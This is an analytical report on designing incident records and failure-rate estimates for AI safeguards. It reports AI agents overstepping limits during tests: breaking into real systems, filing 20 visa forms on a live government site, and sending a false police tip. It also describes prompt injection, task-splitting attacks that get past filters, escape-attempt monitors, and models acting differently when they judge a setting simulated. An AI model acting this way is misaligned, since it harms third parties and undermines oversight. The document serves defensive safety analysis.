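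These schemes also tend to do better in interviews than in measurements. Birkeli and colleagues cite a review of similar positive-psychology programs in which 12 of 14 outcomes based on interviews and similar methods were positive, but only 7 of 40 quantitative outcomes improved significantly. People may like a scheme even if it has little other effect. The surveys may also miss something real, or researchers may be more likely to publish favorable interviews.

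### Hollnagel and Leveson

Because the trial evidence is limited, much of the case for good-care records rests on theory. Erik Hollnagel bases his case for Safety-II partly on the everyday adjustments staff make when procedures fall short. He also argues, as Birkeli and colleagues summarize in their review, that success is far more common than failure and so offers more opportunities to learn.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, attacked this view in *Safety III* (2020). She argued that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man, because engineers in fields such as aviation analyze hazards before a system goes into use and design it to control them, rather than only fixing causes after accidents. Her alternative, which she calls Safety-III, starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back to the conditions that could lead to them. Designers then try to eliminate or control those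 conditions throughout the system, including its management. She also wants them to design for human adaptation by leaving operators enough flexibility to handle surprises.

Supporters of Safety-II can reasonably reply that their account of traditional safety practice, which critics call a straw man, fits hospitals somewhat better than it fits aircraft manufacturing. Nobody designed a typical hospital as a single system in the way that engineers design an airliner, and incident reporting has been central to patient safety. The results have been disappointing. Birkeli and colleagues note that between 3% and 16% of hospital patients suffer harm from their care and that this does not seem to be improving. They also point out that staff underreport errors, partly for fear of blame.

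We find the argument about adaptation much more convincing than the one about numbers. Studying ordinary work is a good way to find out how people cope, but a large number of successes is not in itself much evidence about a safeguard. Ten thousand uneventful drug rounds provide little evidence of whether a double-check works, because most of them had no error for it to catch. The few rounds with an error are far more informative, whether or not the check caught it.

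The dispute also matters less for recovery fields than for good-care records. An engineer who follows Leveson would want to know whether a control worked when it was needed, and a follower of Hollnagel would want to know how people recovered from an error. Both could use the answer to Oregon's question, although Hollnagel's followers would want much more detail than a choice of five answers can give.

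### Which mechanism has more support

We think the recovery field is clearly better than a good-care record for finding out which safeguards work, because it always concerns an actual error that something had to stop. It also adds only one question to a form that staff already fill in. The Cedars-Sinai study suggests that analysts can usually identify what stopped the error.

Neither Oregon's form nor the Cedars-Sinai study shows that recording what caught an error makes patients safer. Researchers have done more to test the effects of recording good care. Their tests support the claims that staff often like these reports and that frequent praise for a specific behavior may encourage more of it, but they do not yet show that collecting examples of excellence makes hospitals safer.

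An organization that wants both kinds of record could start with the recovery field and use good-care reports to change particular habits. For that purpose, PRAISe is probably a better model than an open invitation to report anything excellent. Ideally, a second unit would receive no praise until the trial is over, for comparison.

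## Designing safeguard fields for an AI incident record

Oregon's pharmacy form has one question about what finally stopped an error. An AI incident may involve several safeguards, sometimes belonging to different organizations, so its record needs an entry for each one, including any that failed first. Some readers will use the record to reconstruct a single incident and others to look for patterns across many, a distinction made by Sidhu and colleagues. Reconstructing an incident requires a detailed account, while finding patterns requires fixed answers that an analyst can count.

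The format below could serve both. Most of its fields already exist elsewhere. Those marked "new" have no close equivalent in the main AI, aviation or hospital forms.

| Field | What the reporter enters | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Threat or error | What set off the event, and whether it was an attack, a human mistake or an AI system's own action | Borrowed from AI databases |
| Worst likely outcome | The most serious harm the event was likely to cause, and roughly how many people it would have affected | Borrowed from European aviation |
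| Actual outcome | The harm that occurred, if any | Borrowed from AI databases |
| Safeguards in order | Each safeguard in the path of the event, with its type and owner | Adapted from European aviation and the Agent Incident Registry |
| Status of each | Stopped, limited, failed, bypassed, remained, absent or unknown | Adapted from the same two; "limited" is new |
| Basis for each status | Known or assumed, with the evidence | Borrowed from European aviation and the GMF taxonomy |
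| Anything else that ended the event | Improvisation, luck or unknown | Adapted from Oregon's question; luck is new as a separate answer |
| Detection | Who or what noticed the event, when, and how long after it began | Date borrowed; the rest is new to AI forms |
| Judge | Who chose the statuses, and whether they work for the owner of the system or safeguard | New |
| Versions | The exact model, and the version of each safeguard | Model version borrowed; separate safeguard versions are new |
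| Attempts covered | How many similar actions the record describes | New |

### Choosing a status

The reporter should name the worst likely outcome rather than the worst imaginable one, because even a stolen password could conceivably lead to a national blackout. European aviation grades severity mainly by possible deaths. That works poorly for fraud or leaked data, so an AI record would do better with a short description of the possible harm and a rough number of people who could have been affected.

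The seven statuses need strict definitions:

- **Stopped:** the threat reached the safeguard, which ended the event.
- **Limited:** the safeguard reduced or delayed the harm without ending the event.
- **Failed:** the threat reached the safeguard, which did not do its job.
- **Bypassed:** the threat took a route that the safeguard did not cover.
- **Remained:** the safeguard was in place, but the event ended before reaching it.
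- **Absent:** the safeguard was not in place, although the system's design or normal practice called for it.
- **Unknown:** the evidence does not settle the question.

The label "limited" lets reporters credit safeguards that weaken a threat before something else stops it, which they cannot do with the aviation labels. Separating "failed" from "bypassed" helps identify the repair needed, since a filter that misclassified a dangerous message needs better detection, while one that never received it needs wider coverage. The condition on "absent" keeps reporters from listing every safeguard anyone could have installed.

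Reporters should not enter a guess as a safeguard's status. In its assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its released products "would add a layer of defense these incidents lacked". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the tests deliberately ran without those safeguards, so their status should be "absent, known". Any prediction about whether they would have stopped the models belongs in the notes.

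Those incidents also show why the record should have a field for the delay before detection. A monitor that raises an alarm within seconds can limit an attack, but a review months later mostly helps to prevent the next one. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts (records of what its models read and did) and found four cases. One dated from January and was disclosed in September, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that an earlier scan had missed it.

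The model and its safeguards need separate version numbers because one can get worse while the other gets better. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acts as an agent, including against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email hijack the agent. With the company's safeguards in place, the gap closed. If a record named only the model, a reader might credit Opus 4.8 with resistance that came from the safeguards.

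### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior by Claude models. One was wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so details of the visa case come from the press.

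*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load. That explanation is plausible but less well supported than the other claims.

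The completed record would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | During tests, an AI agent submitted forms to a live government site; no attacker |
| Worst likely outcome | False entries in visa records and wasted staff time |
| Actual outcome | 20 applications filed, none processed |
| Safeguard 1: practice environment | Failed; assumed, from one press report |
| Safeguard 2: block on live websites | Absent; assumed, because the agent reached the site and Anthropic restricted access later |
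| Safeguard 3: instructions limiting what the agent could do | Unknown |
| Safeguard 4: live monitoring of the agent | Unknown; either absent or failed |
| Safeguard 5: the State Department's own checks | Unknown; either stopped the applications or remained |
| Safeguard 6: later review of transcripts | Limited; assumed, because Anthropic could alert officials before anyone processed the forms |
| Anything else that ended the event | Possibly luck |
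| Detection | Anthropic's transcript review, up to about five months after the first application and two months after the others |
| Judge | An outsider working from Anthropic's account and press reports |
| Versions | A Claude model, but reports conflict on which; safeguard versions unknown |
| Attempts covered | 20 |

Anthropic's safeguards did not keep the applications from reaching the government. The practice environment seems to have failed, and nothing then stopped the agent from using the real site.

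It is much less clear what prevented harm after that. Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the State Department had processed none of the applications. Its staff or software may have set them aside because they were incomplete, which would count as a successful defense credited to the State Department. The applications may instead have stalled because applicants normally have to pay a fee and attend an interview, in which case the later checks were in place but not needed. Or the forms may just have been waiting in a queue. EconoTimes reports only that they were unprocessed when reviewers found them, which does not show that they had been rejected.

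We would enter "unknown" and ask the State Department, which could probably answer in one email. Anthropic is probably right that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but impact describes only the outcome.

A false tip to the Philadelphia police, sent during the same period of testing, left better evidence of a safeguard. Stan reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form about a murder case, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, and left the contact details blank. Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that the tip was marked as spam. If that label kept detectives from acting on the tip, it was the stopping barrier, even though it wasn't designed for AI agents. An investigator would still need to find out who applied the label and when.

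The tip also shows why the record should say who assessed the incident. The police department called the delay in notifying it unacceptable, while Anthropic included the tip among cases with minimal impact. Both could be right, since the police were judging the notification and Anthropic the effects, but readers should still know that Anthropic was assessing its own tests.

The press accounts disagree on facts that a developer could easily supply. Izvestia Ukraine attributes the visa applications to Haiku 4.5 as well, but EconoTimes reports that a different model sent the police tip. Izvestia Ukraine also says the tests barred the model from creating accounts and making purchases. It is unclear whether these instructions applied in the visa tests, so that safeguard is marked "unknown" in the record.

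Anthropic has since changed its tests. Stan reports that the company turned off live internet access during tests, while EconoTimes describes a narrower restriction. Either way, the change belongs in a separate follow-up note, because listing it among the safeguards would make the agent look better contained than it was at the time.

### What logs can establish

Investigators could resolve many of these unknowns with logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the information they need to explain an agent's failure. It sorts causes into system factors, such as training data or the software around the model; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page or a tool that stops working; and cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a bad choice or carries out its choice badly. "Cognitive" here describes mistakes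 visible in the agent's behavior and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log what goes into and comes out of every component, including classifiers and other guardrails. They want these logs mainly to explain failures, but the same logs would document safeguards that worked. Adapted for that purpose, their advice looks like this:

| Question about a safeguard | Log that could answer it |
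|---|---|
| Was it switched on, and in which version? | System settings and change log |
| Did the threat reach it? | Time-stamped inputs to the safeguard |
| What did it decide? | Its output, preferably with its risk score and the threshold for blocking |
| Did the agent's action take effect anyway? | Responses and error messages from the tool or website |
| What was the agent responding to? | Prompts, web pages and the model's reasoning trace |

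In the visa case, the last page the government site returned would be especially useful, because a confirmation would show that the site accepted the form and an error message might show that it did not. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep details of errors caused by paywalls and bot detection. These errors are often the only evidence a developer has that someone else's safeguard stopped its agent.

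Without logs, an outsider often can't tell a failed safeguard from a missing one. One example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a crafted email. Ezell and colleagues conclude from public information that the software around the model did not filter the malicious input or catch the harmful output. But Microsoft has not published the design of that software, so a filter might have failed or there might have been no suitable filter. The safeguard's entry in the record therefore has to be "unknown" until someone with access checks.

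Even complete logs have limits. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task, does not always reflect what led to its answer. In the visa case, Anthropic could tell from its logs that the agent pressed "submit" but not what officials did with the form.

Logs also have to last until the incident is reported. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic evidently kept its own test transcripts for longer, but under the 30-day rule the log of the May visa application would have been deleted by the end of June, at least three months before the company told officials about it.

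Keeping every conversation for years would be expensive and bad for privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest a limited default period, with longer storage for riskier uses such as agents that can make purchases. We would add a small, separate safeguard log that holds only the time, the type of threat, the safeguard's version and its decision. A developer could keep that log for two years or more, even after deleting the conversation text. Investigators could use it to see which safeguards were running and what they did, but not to check whether a particular block was right.

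Someone also has to review the logs. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asks whether the company collected network logs from its test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. A record's detection field could include both answers.

### When a filter blocks millions of requests

Nobody can write a full record for every message that a popular chatbot's filter blocks. At half an hour each, recording three million blocks a month would take 1.5 million hours. But if developers recorded only the blocks they found interesting, readers would learn little about how the filter usually performs.

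We would combine full records, automatic counts and random samples. A block should get a full record if any of these is true:

- the worst likely outcome was serious, such as many deaths or the loss of an essential service
- the safeguard that stopped the event was the last one in place
- an earlier safeguard failed in a way the developer had not seen before
- the event ended through improvisation or luck

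The developer's software would count all the other blocks by month, type of threat and safeguard version. Reviewers would then read a random sample to estimate how many of those blocks stopped real threats. Suppose they read 1,000 of the three million blocked requests and judge 620 to be real threats. The estimated share is then 62%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the filter stopped an estimated 1.77 to 1.95 million real threats that month. At three minutes per request, the review would take 50 hours.

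A simple random sample is a poor way to study rare dangers, though. If 300 of the three million blocks involved biological weapons, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including one or more of them. The developer should sample each type of threat separately and read a larger share of the dangerous blocks, or all of them if there are only 300. Analysts would then weight each group by its true size to estimate the overall total.

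Some blocks already alert a person, so recording them would take little extra work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The person who answers the alert could fill in most of the safeguard fields in a few minutes.

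The developer also needs a rule for what counts as one event. If somebody rewords the same request 40 times in an hour, a filter might log 40 blocks for one would-be attacker. Conversely, The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate test runs, and that Anthropic counted these as a single incident.

A reasonable rule is to put attempts in the same record if they share a source, a target and a set of safeguards, and to enter the number of attempts separately. If the developer changes the model or a safeguard partway through, later attempts should go in a new record because they test something different. The 20 visa applications fit in one record for now, but they should be split into two if Anthropic's logs show that it used a different model in August than in May.

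### True blocks and false alarms

The sample is useful only if reviewers can tell a true block from a false alarm. Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes will produce many false alarms if harmless messages greatly outnumber harmful ones. In the example, reviewers judged 38% of the blocks to be false alarms, or 1.14 million a month. If the chatbot received a billion harmless messages that month, wrongly blocking only about one in 900 of them would produce that many false alarms.

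We would count a block as true if the message contained what the filter was supposed to stop. Whether the message would have caused harm if it had gone through is often a guess, so any opinion on that belongs in the notes.

Some cases will remain hard under that definition. A request for code that exploits a software flaw may come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it. The account's history, the user's next messages, or an appeal from someone whose work the filter interrupted may help reviewers decide which. If the evidence is still unclear, reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", because forcing them to choose would make the resulting number look more precise without adding information.

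Reviewers should not see the filter's risk score before they decide, because a score of 0.98 is hard to ignore. Two reviewers should also assess at least some of the sample independently.

The spam label on the Philadelphia tip was correct, since an AI model sent the message, but a frightened witness might also leave the contact fields blank. Someone who knew only about this false tip would probably overrate whatever process marked it as spam.

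### A model's own refusal

It makes sense to include refusals in a record of successful defenses, because a refusal often ends an attempted misuse before any other safeguard has to act. But a refusal comes from the model that the other safeguards are there to control, so it is not independent of the model in the way a separate filter can be.

We would record a model's restraint as a safeguard only when the danger comes from outside the agent. If a user asks for ransomware, for example, the refusal is a safeguard with its own status. If the danger is the agent's own mistake, the model's restraint should not get an entry, because the record would then count the mistake twice, once as the error and again as a failed safeguard. The visa record therefore has no line for the model's judgment.

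The one exception is when an agent begins a harmful action, notices the problem and undoes it. An AI record could list self-correction as a separate answer, as Oregon's form does.

Ezell and colleagues note that training feedback that rewards harmless behavior can also lead to excessive refusals. Refusals therefore need the same sampling as filter blocks, but reviewers will often find them harder to count, because a model may answer only part of a request or give a weaker answer without saying so.

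A model's restraint may also depend on whether it believes its situation is real. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company called concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. That is somewhat reassuring, but the environment really was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real situations. When a model's refusal or failure to refuse matters to an event, the record should include what the model wrote about whether its surroundings were real.

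### How well coders agree

Two people who read the same evidence should usually enter the same status, but there is little sign yet that they would. The observers at American Airlines often chose different labels before they had a codebook, and CSET's annotators disagreed about less tangible harms. Kumar and colleagues report that a second person checked all 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry and their existing labels. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it does not measure agreement, because a reviewer who can see the first person's label is more likely to accept it.

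A proper test would have two coders work separately. Even then, the percentage of matching answers can be misleading when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder marks 80% of safeguards "unknown", which is the share of Agent Incident Registry records without a safeguard outcome. If both assigned the label at random, they would both choose "unknown" 64% of the time and both choose some other status 4% of the time. They would therefore agree on whether the outcome was known in 68% of cases without reading anything. If they actually agreed in 80% of cases, kappa would be:

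(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

So an agreement rate that looks respectable would be only a bit more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

We expect coders to agree on "stopped" when a filter's log shows the block. They will probably disagree most about "failed" versus "bypassed" and "absent" versus "unknown", because news reports rarely contain enough detail to separate them. Requiring positive evidence that a safeguard was missing before coders enter "absent" would help with the second pair. The worst likely outcome may be even harder to code, because coders have to imagine something that did not happen.

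Before any database adopts the format, coders from at least two organizations should try it on about 100 safeguards drawn from real incidents. If they agree on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to find the worst problems. If coders can't reliably separate "failed" from "bypassed" even after training, the database should merge the two categories.

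Language models could do some of the coding. Sidhu and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Mylius used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. But two runs of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would not be good evidence that either is right. People would still need to code a sample independently.

### Keeping the list of safeguard types current

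Records from different companies are comparable only if a term such as "output filter" means much the same thing in each. The eleven kinds of guardrail in the Agent Incident Registry are a reasonable starting list, but any list will become outdated. Popchanovska and colleagues had to extend the taxonomy they borrowed. Ezell and colleagues expect the common causes of agent incidents to change, and want reporters to be able to name new ones.

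A two-level list of safeguards would probably last longer. The top level would describe where a safeguard acts, for example on the model, its inputs, outputs, permissions or surroundings, or the people who review its work. These categories should rarely change. The lower level would name particular techniques, such as a classifier that reads an agent's planned action before it runs, and editors could revise this level every six months.

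Reporters would also need an "other" option with space for a description. If, say, ten reports in six months described the same unlisted safeguard, the editors would add a type for it. They should never delete an old type or give its code a new meaning, because that would change the meaning of earlier records without notice. They could instead retire the old type and note which newer type replaced it.

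Each record should keep the reporter's original description alongside the code, so that coders could re-sort old records if the editors later split "human review" into review before an action and review afterward. That distinction would matter a lot in the visa case, because the only known human review came after the agent had filed all 20 forms.

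## From defense records to failure rates and deployment decisions

A developer that samples the messages its filter blocks and searches for harmful ones it misses can begin to estimate the filter's probability of failure on demand, which is the number of failures divided by the number of demands. Harmless messages do not count as demands.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a filter faces 300 real attacks and stops them all. The observed failure rate is zero, but a filter that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect run, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Analysts approximate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attacks. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 attacks without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

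Bayesian updating gives a best estimate as well as a bound. The analyst starts with a prior, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed before the data came in, and revises it as demands accumulate. A Beta distribution is convenient because the revision is simple addition: one of its two numbers goes up by one with each failure, and the other with each success. The uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, starts both numbers at 1. After two failures in 1,000 demands, the mean estimate is:

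(1 + 2) ÷ (2 + 1,000) ≈ 0.3%

The 95% range runs from 0.06% to 0.72%.

The filter that failed twice has a better record than the one with no failures. From the same prior, 300 demands without a failure give a mean failure rate of 0.33% and a 95% upper bound of 1%, while the upper bound for the filter that failed twice is 0.63%. A manager who chose the filter with no failures would have less evidence that it is reliable.

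Even a low failure rate may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Banning the account after five attempts cuts that to about 5%, provided the person can't open another one. Developers therefore need to know how many attackers eventually succeed, as well as how many attempts do.

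### Missed failures and false alarms

The two failures in 1,000 are only the ones somebody noticed, and some of the 998 blocks were probably false alarms. Both problems make the filter look better than it is. Suppose reviewers judge that 62% of the blocks stopped real threats, and that the developer discovers only one in five of the filter's failures:

| Correction | Failures | Demands | Failure rate |
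|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Remove false alarms | 2 | 621 | 0.3% |
| Add undetected failures | 10 | 1,008 | 1.0% |
| Both | 10 | 629 | 1.6% |

The corrected rate is eight times the original one, and most of the change comes from the undetected failures.

The developer would need evidence for the one-in-five figure. It could plant 100 harmful conversations among those the filter let through and see how many its later checks find. If they find 20, the true detection rate is probably between 13% and 29%, so the two known failures imply a total of about 7 to 15. That range doesn't account for chance variation in the number of known failures. Planted conversations may also be easier to find than those of an attacker who is trying to hide.

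A filter that isn't running fails on every demand. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that classifiers meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A log of blocks for those chats would have been empty for the whole period, and a reader could easily have mistaken that for an absence of threats. If a filter fails on 1% of demands while running and is switched off for another 2%, its overall failure rate is about 3%, and a developer that measures only the running filter would miss about two-thirds of the failures.

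### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose that a model's refusals and its output filter each fail on 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 1% of 1% of attacks, or 0.01%. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as a phrasing that fools both. The shared failures then affect 0.1% of attacks, and the remaining failures coincide only by chance:

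0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

About 11 attacks in 10,000, rather than 1, would get past both safeguards. Engineers call this the beta-factor model, which is unrelated to the Beta distribution.

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.11% to 0.10%, because that weakness would defeat all three at once. A third safeguard that also failed 1% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 0.001%.

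Records that list each safeguard in order can reveal this problem. In the example, the filter misses 1% of all attacks but 11% of those that got past the model's refusal. A developer whose logs show a gap like that should not multiply the two safeguards' overall failure rates. This holds whether a single trick fools both safeguards or the attacks that beat the refusal are just harder in general.

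### Nuclear reactors that came close

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s Accident Sequence Precursor program has combined failure rates with records of real events since 1979. A precursor is an event that made damage to a reactor's core more likely. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff screen every event report that plants submit, then use a computer model of the plant to work out how close the more serious events came to core damage.

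For an event such as a loss of outside power, NRC analysts estimate the probability of core damage given that the event happened. For a fault that only left equipment unavailable, they estimate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if that increase is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000, and it uses significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

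Under the "failure memory approach" described in NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), analysts afterward assign a chance of failure even to equipment that worked during the event. In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and its emergency diesel generators and backup water pumps started. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) puts the probability of core damage at four in a million, because the backups might not have worked.

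The treatment of shared causes matters even more. Imagine a plant with two generators that each fail 1% of the time, with a tenth of those failures due to a shared cause. The plant loses outside power, one generator fails and the other starts. Suppose that if both had failed, there would have been a one in 1,000 chance of core damage:

| How the analyst treats the generator that worked | Its chance of failing | Chance of core damage |
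|---|---|---|
| It worked, so it could not have failed | 0% | 0 |
| It fails independently of the other | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| It may share the other's fault | 11% | About 1 in 9,000 |

Only the last treatment makes the event an important precursor. The NRC uses a more detailed model, but it also raises the estimated chance of a shared failure after one component fails. It does not lower that estimate if the surviving component then passes a test. This seems right, because even a generator with an 11% chance of failing would pass a single test 89% of the time.

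AI developers could score near misses in much the same way. If a model fails to refuse a request for ransomware and an output filter blocks the program, the analyst would ask how often the filter misses programs that have got past the refusal, and what would have happened if it had missed this one. This approach bases a safeguard's credit on its own record, whereas the European aviation scheme gives a barrier the same weight everywhere.

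The NRC's results also show why a count of near misses is a poor measure of risk. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Staff analyzed 24 of them and found nine precursors, plus a tenth from an inspection. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the program. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

The count also depends on the threshold, which for such events varies by plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 had an estimated six in a million chance of leading to core damage, higher than the South Texas figure. It did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

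Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. That may be true, but with about seven precursors a year, a moderate deterioration could go unnoticed. Hunter also notes that diesel generator failures led to 16 precursors in the latest three years, which ties the program's record.

### Updating the odds in a chemical plant

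Chemical plants are a closer parallel to layered AI safeguards in that minor upsets are common and several safety systems may respond in turn. A conventional plant risk assessment doesn't change as upsets accumulate. In 2006 the chemical engineers Meel and Seider proposed using records of near misses and incidents to keep the estimate up to date. *Dynamic risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory* builds on their method, updating both the likelihood of an upset and the failure probability of the safety systems. Kalantarnia, in a thesis on the approach, traces it to the nuclear industry's use of precursors.

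The method needs to know how far each upset got. A near miss counts as a success for the system that stopped it and as a failure for each system it had already passed. In a simplified, invented example, a plant has 50 upsets in a year. Operators deal with 45, an automatic shutdown stops four more, and a relief valve stops the last one:

| Safety system | Failure rate before the year | Demands | Failures | Updated failure rate |
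|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator responds to alarm | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Automatic shutdown | 5% | 5 | 1 | 8% |
| Relief valve | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0.99% |

The plant had no accident that year, so a record of accidents alone would not have shown any increase in risk. But the estimated chance of an upset defeating all three systems rose from 0.005% to 0.008%. At 50 upsets a year, this shortens the expected time between accidents from 400 years to about 250.

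The estimate is weakest for the relief valve, which faced only one demand. Its failure rate comes almost entirely from the prior, which in this example has the weight of 100 earlier demands. An analyst who began with a uniform prior for all three systems would predict an accident about every two years. Engineers can often base the prior for a valve on years of tests of similar valves. An AI developer may have no comparable data for its last safeguard, which is also reached by the fewest threats.

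The published work demonstrates the method on a simple case study, which shows how the updating works but not that the predictions are accurate.

### When the threat adapts

An AI filter can become less reliable when someone publishes its weaknesses, whereas a diesel generator does not. Suppose a filter fails on 1% of attacks, and then 5% of attackers obtain a technique that works 90% of the time. The overall failure rate rises to about 5.5%, and no number of earlier successes would have predicted it. Past records are therefore good evidence about known attacks but much weaker evidence about future ones.

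The safeguards change as well. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, added a new cybersecurity classifier by the end of the month and retrained its biology classifier in August. The company's description of its cyber classifiers warns that they may change again as Anthropic learns from their behavior in the real world. An analyst has to decide how much an old version's record counts toward the new one. If the old filter failed ten times in 1,000 demands and the new one has failed twice in 1,000, then, with a uniform prior to begin with:

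| Treatment of the old version's record | Estimated failure rate of the new version |
|---|---|
| Count it in full | 0.65% |
| Count each old demand as a tenth of a new one | 0.36% |
| Ignore it | 0.30% |

The right weight depends on how much the filter changed, which is partly a matter of judgment. Publishing the estimate under two or three weights would let readers see whether the choice of weight matters.

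The demands are also not a random sample. If 30 people make ten attempts each, and each person's attempts usually all succeed or all fail, the developer has closer to 30 independent demands than 300. If the defense never failed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then nearly 10% instead of 1%. Common, clumsy attacks may dominate the count, while the skilled attackers who matter most contribute only a handful.

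AI developers do have some advantages over nuclear engineers. The NRC's database holds only 341 shared-cause failures from 1989 to 2021, but a popular chatbot's filter may face more attacks than that in an hour. A developer can also easily replay old attacks against a new filter. So the nuclear and chemical methods are useful for AI mainly as a way to organize evidence, especially evidence about safeguards that worked and about shared causes of failure. Their assumption that failure rates stay fairly stable does not fit AI well.

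### Red-team tests and field records

Most published failure rates for AI safeguards come from red teams, people a developer pays or invites to attack its system. Red-team tests avoid some of the worst problems with field records because the developer knows how many attacks took place, knows that they were attacks, and can see which ones succeeded. The developer can also run these tests before release.

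The difficulty is that testers do not attack in the same proportions as real users. In the invented example below, a red team spends half its effort on splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, while hardly any real attackers do so at first:

| Type of attack | Failure rate in tests | Share of red-team attempts | Share of real attempts, at first | Share after the trick spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
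| Direct request | 0.1% | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Reworded request | 1% | 30% | 9% | 10% |
| Task split into pieces | 10% | 50% | 1% | 30% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **5.3%** | **0.3%** | **3.2%** |

All three overall rates describe the same filter. The red team can measure how well the filter handles each type of attack, and field records can show which types people are using. Combining the two gives a better estimate of the overall rate than either could alone, and the developer can update that estimate without new tests when the mix of attacks changes.

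The field figures would still be somewhat too optimistic, because split tasks are hard to recognize and are probably more common than the logs show. An average over all attackers is also a poor basis for decisions about catastrophic misuse, where one skilled attacker may matter more than 10,000 clumsy ones. The 10% failure rate for split tasks is more useful for those decisions.

### Safety cases for misuse

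Some developers and researchers want to organize such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument, based on capability tests, that the model could not provide dangerous help. Once a model has that capability, the developer needs a control case, an argument that the model's safeguards prevent misuse. Records of successful defenses are relevant only to the control case.

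*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant. It measures the time an attacker must spend to get around the safeguards, rather than the share of attacks that fail. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. To avoid interrupting the test, the developer doesn't ban testers' accounts, but adds the time a real attacker would need to recover from each ban they would have received.

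The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of serious attempts a year, D is the damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance that a person succeeds after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. The developer calculates this with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

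Suppose somebody needs 40 harmful answers and can use two a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards takes an extra half-day per answer, the project takes 40 days. If 30% of people would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 40, and everyone who persists succeeds, the safeguards prevent two-thirds of the successes.

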